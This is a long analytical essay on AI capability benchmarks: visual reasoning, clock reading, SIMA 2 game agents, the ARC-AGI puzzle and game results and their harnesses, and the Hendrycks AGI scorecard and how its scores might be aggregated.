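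A later result suggests that giving the model a better image helps, as it should if the encoder discards detail. *ResVision* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a newer model, scored about 55% on BabyVision when it received the images directly, and about 81% with a method that resizes each image and lets the model inspect parts of it without losing the context. That closes about two-thirds of the gap to the adults. Resizing an image can't teach a model to reason about space, so much of what looked like poor reasoning must have been poor perception. Either problem could explain the remaining 13 points.

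Researchers disagree about how much visual detail spatial reasoning needs. Balaban and Ullman argue from studies of aphantasia, the inability to form mental images, that people can simulate how objects move without picturing them in fine detail. Luo, Gao and Deng (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy*, reply that people with aphantasia may still represent the details unconsciously. In 12 people who lost their mental imagery through brain injury, the damage affected areas connected to a region that produces imagery. It did not significantly affect the prefrontal areas, where Luo and colleagues think the brain keeps track of how the details relate. If they are right, a workspace like Magnan and Kozlowski's, with a few dozen numbers for each object, might be enough for a triangle and a cup but not for a real kitchen. However, their argument depends on a contested theory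 of consciousness, and they accept that machines might reason about space in some other way.

Visual reasoning also covers too many different skills to be treated as a single weakness. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) tested models on ten categories of visual reasoning, running the flagship models at low reasoning effort to save money. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 47.5%, compared with 15.6% for the much older GPT-4o, but Gemini's scores ranged from 4.8% to 76% across categories.

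Pictures may no longer be the main obstacle for the newest models. *DominoBench* (2026) tests multi-step physical reasoning with 38 puzzles, which two models received both as images and as text. Over four versions of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 49% exactly correct answers in both forms, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 52% with images and 46% with text. Neither model did better with text, unlike Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the older tasks, and both got about half the answers wrong. On the two versions that every model took, GPT-6 Astra scored 53% and 55%, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 53% and 79%. With so few puzzles, one answer changes a score by 2.6 points, so small differences between models mean little.

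### Calendars and clocks

"Temporal understanding" covers at least four abilities:

- putting events in order and calculating dates
- reading clocks and calendars
- keeping track of time while acting
- retaining what was learned from one session to the next

Calculating dates requires no vision. If an invoice dated 31 January 2026 is due in 45 days, the due date is 17 March, because February has 28 days that year. A model can make a mistake when it counts the days in words, but a one-line program gives the right answer every time. A program can also sort events easily if every event has a date. Sorting is harder when a document says only that the board approved the loan "after the merger", because the model has to work out the order before a program can sort the events.

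Calendar tests also require models to read an image. *Lost in Time* (2025) tested seven multimodal models on calendars for ten years, with six types of question for each, and scored whether they named the right day of the week. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so even a full set of scores would reveal little about current systems. A program can work out the weekday from the date alone.

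Clock faces are a harder test, and more recent models have taken it. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* shows models analogue clocks and sets four kinds of question:

1. Decide whether the clock shows a possible time and, if it does, report the time and any date on the face.
2. Add or subtract an amount of time.
3. Turn one of the hands by a given angle and report the result.
4. Treat the time as New York summer time and convert it to the time in other places.

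When the test came out, people scored 89.1% and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.3%, according to The Decoder. A later version of the leaderboard lists people at 90.7% and the best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, at 39.4%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a top model score of 50.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 18.9% on the later leaderboard, so the test or the way of running it must have changed a little. The increase in the top score is still large, but these figures don't measure it exactly.

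Longer reasoning doesn't seem to help models read clocks. The version of Qwen3-VL that answers directly scored 39.4%, and the version trained to reason at length scored 14.4%. GPT-5's chat version scored 32.8%, compared with 11.1% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. On BabyVision, the reasoning version of the same Qwen model scored slightly higher, 22.2% to 19.5%. Reasoning in words may not correct a misjudged minute-hand angle, and may even lead a model to abandon a correct first reading. But the paired versions also differ in their training, so the extra reasoning may not be what lowered the clock scores.

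Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, suggest a more ordinary cause. Models have probably trained on too few pictures of clocks showing different times. Advertisements, for instance, usually show watches set to about ten past ten. Fu and colleagues tested whether training GPT-4.1 on more examples would solve the problem. Models were making progress, but their ability to generalise to unfamiliar clocks was still limited, whereas a child who has learned to tell the time on one clock can usually read another.

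None of this matters much on a computer, which already has the time in digital form. It matters when the only source is a picture, such as a photograph of a pressure gauge. A program can convert the reading into other units, but if the model misreads the needle, the program will convert the wrong number.

### Learning to act in game worlds

Keeping track of time and remembering lessons matter most to a system that acts, and the ability to act is tested separately. In *SIMA 2* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind measured how well Gemini could play three-dimensional games in which players explore, build, gather resources and fight. The model received the same video frames as a human player and wrote its key presses and mouse movements as text, which software then carried out. Tasks included lifting a cube, gathering wood and watering a plant.

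Without special training, Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, completed 3.2% of the tasks across ten game worlds, and the more capable Gemini Pro completed 7%. Because the researchers had put considerable work into the prompts, they concluded that skilled action doesn't emerge from current training on language and images, which is consistent with LeCun's view.

They then trained Flash-Lite in three stages:

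1. It learned to imitate recordings of people playing, each matched to a written instruction. In some sessions, one person gave the instructions and another carried them out.
2. A smaller set of examples, to which Gemini Pro had added reasoning and dialogue, taught it to connect what it says with what it does.
3. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for completing tasks that a program could check.

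The resulting agent, SIMA 2, succeeded about twice as often as DeepMind's previous agent and came close to matching experienced human players. LeCun would have been less likely to predict this, since SIMA 2 is still a language model that writes one token after another. Developers could supply what Gemini lacked by training it with recordings and rewards, without replacing its design.

"Close to human" needs some qualification. The people had to work within the agent's time limits, some as short as three seconds, and they lost points because of slow connections and lapses in attention. They did better with no limit. SIMA 2 also remained weak at combat, such as hunting a deer in the game Valheim, which requires creeping up from downwind, striking quickly and often chasing the animal afterwards.

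The researchers also tried two games that SIMA 2 had never trained on: Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game. In Minecraft, it completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories. People who were new to the games succeeded on about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. The researchers had to use people's first attempts, because players had learned how the game worked after two or three tasks. They warn against comparing these figures too closely with SIMA 2's, because people tended to run out of time, whereas the agent tended to search in the wrong places.

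Training on gameplay made the model worse at other things, even though the researchers mixed in ordinary training data to prevent this. The table shows how far its scores fell, as a percentage of the original model's scores.

| | After imitation | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Graduate-level science questions | −16.3% | −19.5% |

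After these losses, a model that had answered 60% of the science questions correctly would answer about 48%. *SIMA 2* describes the losses as minor, but that is a lot to lose in exchange for learning to play games. The model was small, and a larger one might keep both skills, but DeepMind didn't test one in this experiment. DeepMind also tried dividing the work between two models. Gemini Pro watched the recent video, decided what to do next and gave SIMA 2 instructions in plain language. Together they built a campfire by following a diagram, and Gemini Pro lost none of its own abilities.

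Robotics researchers use a similar method. They take a model trained on language and images and train it further on robots' movements, producing a vision-language-action model. Luo and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which adding a large pretrained vision model to a robot's learning system greatly improved how it handled objects and planned longer tasks. DeepMind hopes that skills learned in games will eventually transfer to robots. So far it has shown that SIMA 2 can find its way around photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, another DeepMind model. But SIMA 2 has no sense of touch and doesn't have to judge how hard to grip a wet glass. Researchers can also reload the game if it fails, whereas a robot that drops a glass may break it.

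### Keeping time and keeping lessons

A language model does not run between messages, so it receives the same input whether a user replies after ten seconds or ten days, unless the harness adds the time to each message. The number of tokens it has written is a poor guide to elapsed time, because a three-word command may run for an hour. METR's time horizons measure tasks by how long they would take a person. An agent may therefore be able to complete a day-long task by that measure without being able to estimate how long it has been working.

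This weakness is easy to work around on a computer. An agent can look up the time whenever it needs to. It might forget to, so the harness can include the time in every message.

Timestamps don't help an agent that is too slow. DeepMind gave up some reasoning ability by building SIMA 2 on Flash-Lite, because a larger model would have taken too long to respond in real time. If a model spends a minute planning how to catch a deer, the deer will be gone before it acts. An agent that processes invoices can usually take the extra minute.

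Memory is similarly divided. Models can remember positions well within a single session. In one of the 2024 tasks, a treasure is hidden in one of several boxes, and each time the model finds it, a new treasure appears in another box. The boxes are renumbered at every step, so the model has to remember their positions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 77% of the time with images and 82% with text. But a session doesn't change the model's weights, so the next session starts with no memory of it unless something else stores what happened.

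One solution is to keep notes. When Gemini Pro directed SIMA 2, it wrote a summary after each look at the video and received that summary the next time, which let it follow a task for longer than its input could hold. Notes can also carry information between sessions, and they work well for facts such as "this customer wants invoices on the first of the month". They work less well for skills, because reading that a deer has to be approached from downwind won't make anyone good at approaching deer.

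The other solution is to keep training. DeepMind tried this in ASKA. Gemini proposed tasks that seemed achievable, SIMA 2 attempted them, and Gemini scored videos of the attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as a success. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts. DeepMind reports that it learned new skills this way with no further human demonstrations. The agent retained what it had practised, but it needed repeated rounds of training, while the human players needed two or three tasks. Each round could also damage other abilities, as the losses in mathematics and science show.

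No single score summarises how well a model retains what it learns. To test this, researchers would have to teach a model something in one session, close the session, and check later whether the model could use the lesson and whether it had lost anything else. They would also have to report separately what the model kept in its notes and what it kept in its weights.

### Bigger models, special training or a tool

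Developers can deal with a weakness by making the model larger, training it on the missing skill, or giving it a tool. The claim that language models are a path to general intelligence depends partly on which of these methods works.

There is little evidence that making models larger is enough to remove these weaknesses. If it were, that would refute critics' premise that more of the same training can't supply the missing ability. The smallest reasoning version of Qwen3-VL that Chen and colleagues tested scored 14.6% on BabyVision. A version twice that size scored 13.1%, and one nearly sixty times larger than the smallest scored 22.2%. At that rate, adding size will not bring models to the adults' 94%. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 67% on one set of questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, from a larger line of models, scored 57%. Giving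 the same answer every time would have scored 49%.

Performance has improved much faster with newer models than with larger ones. But a new model usually has different data, a different vision encoder and more reinforcement learning, so the gains could come from any of these. The gains show that the weaknesses can be reduced, but not that more of the same training would remove them.

The evidence is strongest for special training. SIMA 2 went from almost complete failure to near-human play without a new architecture, so critics can't say that a language model is incapable of learning to act. They can still object that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need a new set of recordings for every kind of activity. The strength of this objection depends on how well training on some tasks transfers to others. If training on ten games makes an eleventh easy, a developer could cover most activities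 with a manageable amount of training, but if every new clock face needs its own examples, the training would never be complete. The evidence on transfer is mixed, since SIMA 2 had partial success in unfamiliar games but models have trouble with unfamiliar clocks. The ARC-AGI puzzles test this kind of learning more directly.

The definition of AGI matters here too. Whether a system learned its work from ten examples or ten million is irrelevant under OpenAI's Charter but central for Chollet, who measures how efficiently a system learns.

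When a program does the date arithmetic for a language model, the model still can't do it reliably, but the two together can. A weakness that a tool can cover is therefore no objection to using a language model as one part of a general system, so it matters how many of the weaknesses tools can cover. They can cover dates, weekdays, elapsed time and written facts. For tangled lines and small details, *ResVision* suggests that better handling of the image can remove much of the difficulty. Catching a deer or gripping a wet glass has no comparable shortcut.

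This favours work done at a computer, where software can already read the time, the records and often the layout of the data. Even there, the tool depends on the model's input. If a model misreads the date on a scanned invoice, the program will add 45 days to the wrong date and return a wrong answer that looks precise.

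## The ARC-AGI puzzles: working out unfamiliar rules

SIMA 2 learned its games from recordings of people and many rounds of reward training, whereas a person can often pick up a new game in a few minutes. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks tests of intelligence should measure this difference. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence by itself, because developers can reach any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Suppose a person reaches a certain standard at chess after 500 games, and a program reaches it after 50 million. They are equally skilled, but the person learned far more from each game. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for how broad and unfamiliar the tasks are and how much the system knew at the start.

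Measuring this requires tasks that nobody could have prepared for. Chollet's first set, now known as ARC-AGI-1, has puzzles made of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help. The rules use only ideas that people seem to have from early childhood, such as that objects persist and that a closed shape has an inside.

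### A small puzzle as numbers

Here is a puzzle in the same style, with 0 for black, 3 for green and 6 for magenta:

```
Before            After
3 3 3 0 3 3 3     3 3 3 0 3 3 3
3 0 3 0 3 0 3     3 6 3 0 3 0 3
3 3 3 0 3 0 3     3 3 3 0 3 0 3
```

In colour, most people would see it at once. The green box on the left is closed, so its inside turns magenta. The one on the right is open at the bottom, so nothing happens to it. Now apply the rule to a new grid:

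```
0 3 3 3 3
0 3 0 0 3
0 3 3 3 3
```

Both of the enclosed black cells should turn magenta. But the first pair also fits a different rule, that a black cell turns magenta if it has green on all four sides. That rule would leave the new grid unchanged, because the two black cells touch. People tend to prefer the rule about closed shapes, and a real puzzle would normally include another example to exclude the alternative.

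A language model usually receives the grid as numbers rather than as a picture. The cell directly below another one comes seven numbers later in a grid seven cells wide, or thirty later in a full-sized grid, so the model has to reconstruct which cells are neighbours, much as the Othello network had to reconstruct the board. The puzzles therefore test some spatial reasoning but hardly any vision, since the model doesn't have to interpret an image.

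### From 20% to more than 90%

In the first public competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the puzzles. It used program search, which means that it tried combinations of simple operations written by its designers until one reproduced the examples. Developers then made language models more than 10,000 times larger between 2020 and early 2024, yet the best score on the puzzles stayed at about 34%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). This is strong evidence for one of Chollet's claims, that larger pre-training runs alone wouldn't produce this ability. Even in March 2026, models that answered without any extended reasoning still did badly on the original puzzles, as the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports. (Chollet and Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, which runs the tests.)

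At the end of 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88%, slightly above the usual estimate for people. It took 13.8 minutes and about $3,400 per puzzle, according to Sherwood News.

ARC Prize released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The format is the same, but the rules have more steps, and people need about five minutes to solve a puzzle instead of 30 seconds. In May 2025, ARC Prize reported that every leading model scored below 5%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring above 90% on both sets at a very low cost per puzzle, according to Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

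Longer reasoning is the first part of the explanation. A model that writes out its reasoning can propose a rule, test it on the second example and drop it if it fails, which a model that answers at once can't do.

Reward training probably contributed too, which makes the scores harder to interpret. A program can check answers to these puzzles automatically, so a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and train on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles that cover most of what the test might contain. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper states that this has probably happened, whether or not developers intended it. It cites reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the code that ARC uses, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC or any colours. This shows that the model was trained on ARC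 material, but not that it knew the answers, because the official tests use private puzzles. Still, a model that has practised on a million similar puzzles isn't facing an unfamiliar one, so some of its score reflects the "bought" skill that Chollet warned about.

Developers also returned to program search, this time with a language model proposing the candidates. In a "refinement loop", the model suggests a solution, tests it on the examples and uses the errors to improve it. At the end of 2025, the company Poetiq reached 54% on ARC-AGI-2 this way at $30 a puzzle, while Claude Opus 4.5 on its own reached 37.6% at $2.20, according to ARC Prize (2025). *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a search program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each.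 When Case and Danger combined it with the neural system that had won the 2025 competition with 24%, the combination scored 31.53%.

Spending mattered most at the beginning. Poetiq spent nearly 14 times as much per puzzle as Opus 4.5 cost and scored 16 points higher. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher at a far lower cost, so by 2026 spending can't have been the main reason scores rose.

Outsiders can't tell how much each of these contributed, because developers changed several at once. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model has learned the rule in a form it can use again. *PotARCin* (2026) examines this by testing models on closely related applications of the original puzzles' rules. ARC Prize changed the format completely in March 2026, which provides another way to test how far the skill extends.

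### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to experiment to work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green meaning "go". They also made the games turn-based, so thinking slowly is not a disadvantage.

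The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Beating the baseline adds a small bonus. Later levels count for more, so the first level of a five-level game is worth one-fifteenth of the total. Thinking doesn't lower the score, since only moves in the game count as actions.

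The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model that completed just the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as the baseline, would have scored 6.7%, so Opus was failing even at most of the easy levels or wasting a great many moves on them. (The first reports gave slightly different figures, with Gemini 3.1 Pro in the lead at 0.37%. At that time the baseline was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize later changed it to roughly the median of the players who finished the level.)

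ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but even a considerably higher score would be well short of 100%.

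GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the private games in July, when it was already above 90% on both sets of puzzles. Part of this gap had a simple explanation, so we can't conclude from the gap alone that most of the model's skill with coloured grids depended on the familiar format.

### What the model was allowed to remember

OpenAI looked at Sol's attempts and found two problems with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and some short notes but not the thinking behind them, and had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One grid contains 4,096 cells, so the limit allows about 42 grids, and a long game can easily need more moves than that.

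OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. With no change to the model, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much.

Chollet accepted that this was fair. In remarks reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses designed for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use. The distinction makes sense because much of the intelligence behind a score can come from the people who built the harness. This happened in one game when researchers at Duke University built a harness around a few of the public games before the launch. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of that game, but it stayed at 0% on another game the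 researchers hadn't seen.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it both ways. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on 55 private games, with the cost of each run (rounded here to the nearest hundred dollars):

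| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra can be compared fairly with earlier models only on the Standard harness, where Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% in July. Many reports instead compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own first report did this.

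In the bottom row of the table, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than it scored on the Standard harness at maximum effort. If "none" means that the model wrote no private reasoning, there was no reasoning to preserve, and most of the gain in that row must have come from a fuller record of the game. For Astra, access to that record seems to have mattered more than longer reasoning.

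Astra's weights were the same in both tests, so the extra 37 points can't have come from them. In that sense, memory belongs to the software around the model, which stores text and returns it. But stored text helps only a model that can use it, and OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view. The Standard harness takes away something Astra learned to rely on, a bit like wiping a person's mind after every move and leaving them a notepad.

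ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. This seems too strict for a comparison with people, since the human testers kept all their thoughts from one move to the next. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, because each gets the same help. The Provider Adapter is the more relevant test of whether a system built on a language model can learn an unfamiliar game, as long as its features are general.

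Neither harness shows that Astra can keep what it learns after a game is over. The Provider Adapter preserves reasoning from only one game, and the weights don't change. A person who had played 55 of these games would probably be quicker at the fifty-sixth, but the test doesn't measure whether Astra would be.

### How Astra played

On the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model had figured out how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected that even a model that could finish the games would need much more trial and error than a person.

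Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and kept track of objects, rules and unfinished plans. In a separate test, where it could run its own code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to predict where the guards would go, and a third to check those predictions against what happened.

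This is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only repeat patterns they have seen, and with Yann LeCun's claim that almost none of today's agents can predict the results of their actions. By his own definition, a program that predicts the next state of a maze from its current state and a proposed move is a world model. LeCun could reply that these games are unusually easy to model, because a cell has one of 16 colours, the same move always has the same result, and there are no carpets or leaves with details that nobody can predict. That would be reasonable, but he would be conceding that language models can build world models where the world is simple enough.

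Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, sees the notes as support for his long-standing view that AI needs explicit symbols and rules. He calls the model impressive but says the key question is how robust this ability is. He expects the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

Chollet had been among the harshest critics of language models. He said that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). But when ARC-AGI-3 was new, he had already said that any rapid improvement on it would be real progress towards AGI (Semafor, *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*). After Astra's results, he said that progress had been twice as fast as he expected and brought his forecast for AGI forward (Pixel Magazine, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks,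 mas acelera previsão de AGI*).

His original objection to scaling still holds in a narrower form. Larger pre-training runs didn't solve the puzzles, and developers had to add long reasoning, reward training and better memory. But they added these to language models, and the resulting models can now work out the rules of a new grid puzzle or game.

### The training before the game

Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus a small bonus for each one they solved. But prices fall quickly, and Chollet's definition depends more on experience than on money.

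By that standard, the evidence has a more serious gap. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a player takes during the game but not the earlier training, while Chollet's definition covers both. A model that had practised on a million invented games of this kind would need few actions in a new one, as an experienced gamer does, and its efficiency would be weaker evidence of intelligence. ARC Prize tried to prevent this by making the private games unlike the public ones and unlike each other. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper still lists training on lookalike games as a danger, which ARC Prize promises only to discount as far as possible. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI trained Astra this way. But as Marcus complains, little is known about how the system works, so outsiders can't rule it out.

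Aguilera Briones raises a different doubt, that a definition tied so closely to one kind of abstract puzzle may measure skill at that kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence. If he is right, Astra's success is weaker evidence of general intelligence than it looks, but the earlier failures were also weaker evidence of its absence. A critic who cited a score of 0.50% in March as proof that something fundamental was missing can't consistently dismiss 62.7% in September.

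His doubt has some support, because Astra's skill hasn't carried over evenly to other puzzles. It solved only about half of the physical reasoning puzzles in DominoBench, even when it received them as text. Photographs of cluttered rooms add the difficulty of recognizing what is in them, which the grids are designed to avoid.

OpenAI spoke of an "AGI era" when it released Astra, but ARC Prize writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It also points out that its games are closed and deterministic. Each has fixed rules and a definite way to win, and most of what people do at work or at home has neither.

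Models took five years to match people on ARC-AGI-1, little more than a year on ARC-AGI-2, and about six months on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves. Case and Danger already refer to a test of open-ended innovation as ARC-AGI-4. Such a test will be much harder to score, because comparing a player's number of moves with a human baseline only works if everyone agrees on when the game has been won.

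## A ten-ability scorecard for general intelligence

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system works out unfamiliar rules. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a small part of general intelligence. Its scorecard gives 5 of 100 points to the two items most like the ARC-AGI puzzles and games. The other 95 points are for abilities such as mathematics, memory, sight and hearing.

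"A Definition of AGI" defines the term as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun.

### Ten abilities from human psychology

The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which guides the design of most major human intelligence tests. Psychologists built it with factor analysis, a method for finding groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. If people who can repeat long strings of digits can usually repeat long lists of words, both tests probably draw on a shared ability. A century of this work produced a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as working memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

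One standard version has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the scorecard leaves out six that are physical or sensory, such as smell and touch. Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors".

The scorecard gives each of its ten abilities 10 points. In people, skill at unfamiliar problems strongly predicts other cognitive scores, which would be a reason to give it more weight. The scorecard doesn't do this, because the same may not be true of AI.

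| Ability | Examples of what the tests require | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Top marks in American pre-university exams | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Count the letters in a word, write an essay | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind an unfamiliar pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reverse a list, answer questions about a long film | 2 | 4 |
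| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spot what is missing from a picture, rotate shapes | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech, say which note is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal, move a mouse pointer | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

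GPT-5 scored 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. Its total was 30 points higher than GPT-4's, and at least 12 of those points came from handling images and sound, which GPT-4 couldn't do at all in these tests.

Most items have a pass mark, so a model can have some of the ability and still score zero. For example, on the pattern puzzles, a model scores 0 points if it does worse than the median person, 1 if it reaches the median and 2 if it reaches the 90th percentile. It takes the puzzles once in words and once in pictures, for a total of up to 4 points.

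Visual reasoning is scored even more strictly. To earn either of the 2 points for it, a model must score above 80% on each of five tests, which include reading clocks and the 2024 spatial tasks on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did badly. GPT-5 earned no points for visual reasoning or for searching a complicated scene. It earned 2 of 4 points for interpreting images and video, and 2 of 3 for generating them.

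The memory test works like this:

1. Show the model something new, such as a limerick, a 3,000-word story or a set of named faces.
2. Give it about 48 hours' worth of other experience, or a week's worth for some items.
3. Start a new session with external tools switched off.
4. Ask it to recall what it learned.

Neither model earned a single point, since without outside software a model keeps nothing from one session to the next.

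In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the scorecard's website. Newer models would probably gain some of the 3 points that GPT-5 lost on reasoning, given their results on ARC-AGI. Gains in visual reasoning are less certain, since the best clock-reading score in Stanford HAI's 2026 index was well below the pass mark.

A score of 100% is also a higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, and many graduates fall short because they have forgotten their calculus. An adult blind from birth would lose all 10 points for visual processing and another 4 for visual working memory, and could score at most 86%. Few people would say that this person lacks general intelligence. So although a full score may be good evidence that a system has general intelligence,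 losing 14 points doesn't prove that the system lacks it.

### Adding up the scores

The total is a simple average, which hides how a system reached it. Suppose a system scores 80% on eight abilities, 40% on one and 0% on the last. Its average is 68%, the same as that of a system with 68% on everything. Other ways of combining the scores give very different results. Most of the common ones belong to one family, the power mean:

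M_p = ((1/n) Σ x_i^p)^(1/p)

In this formula, n is the number of abilities, x_i is the score on each one, and Σ means adding up over all of them. The lower the exponent p, the more heavily low scores count. With p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the n scores multiplied together. With p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls further, it approaches the lowest single score. The table shows the results for the example before and after the weakest ability rises from 0% to 10%.

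| Rule | Weakest ability at 0% | Weakest ability at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 68% | 69% |
| p = 0.5 | 61% | 66% |
| Geometric mean (p → 0) | 0% | 61% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 44% |
| Minimum (p → −∞) | 0% | 10% |

The rules differ in how much a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. The arithmetic mean lets ten extra points in mathematics fully make up for ten fewer in memory. The geometric mean lets doubling one score make up for halving another, but a zero in any ability makes the overall score zero. The harmonic mean penalizes low scores more heavily than the geometric mean does. The minimum uses only the lowest score, so a system with 10% on vision and full marks on everything else ranks no higher than one with 10% on every ability.

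Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean of the ten scores, but they also liken intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which suggests a stricter rule than averaging. They warn that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes a single score that penalises such gaps. The score is the average of the power means for all exponents from −1 to 1. It lowers GPT-4's result from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58%, the total in an earlier edition of the scorecard, to 24%. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would score about 38%, compared with an ordinary average of 90%.

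That figure depends on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero and the harmonic mean impossible to calculate, so he replaces each zero with one-millionth of full marks. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using a thousandth would give 31%, and a hundredth 39%, even though GPT-5's memory would be no better. The choice matters all the more because many of the zeros were given for missing a pass mark, not for showing no ability.

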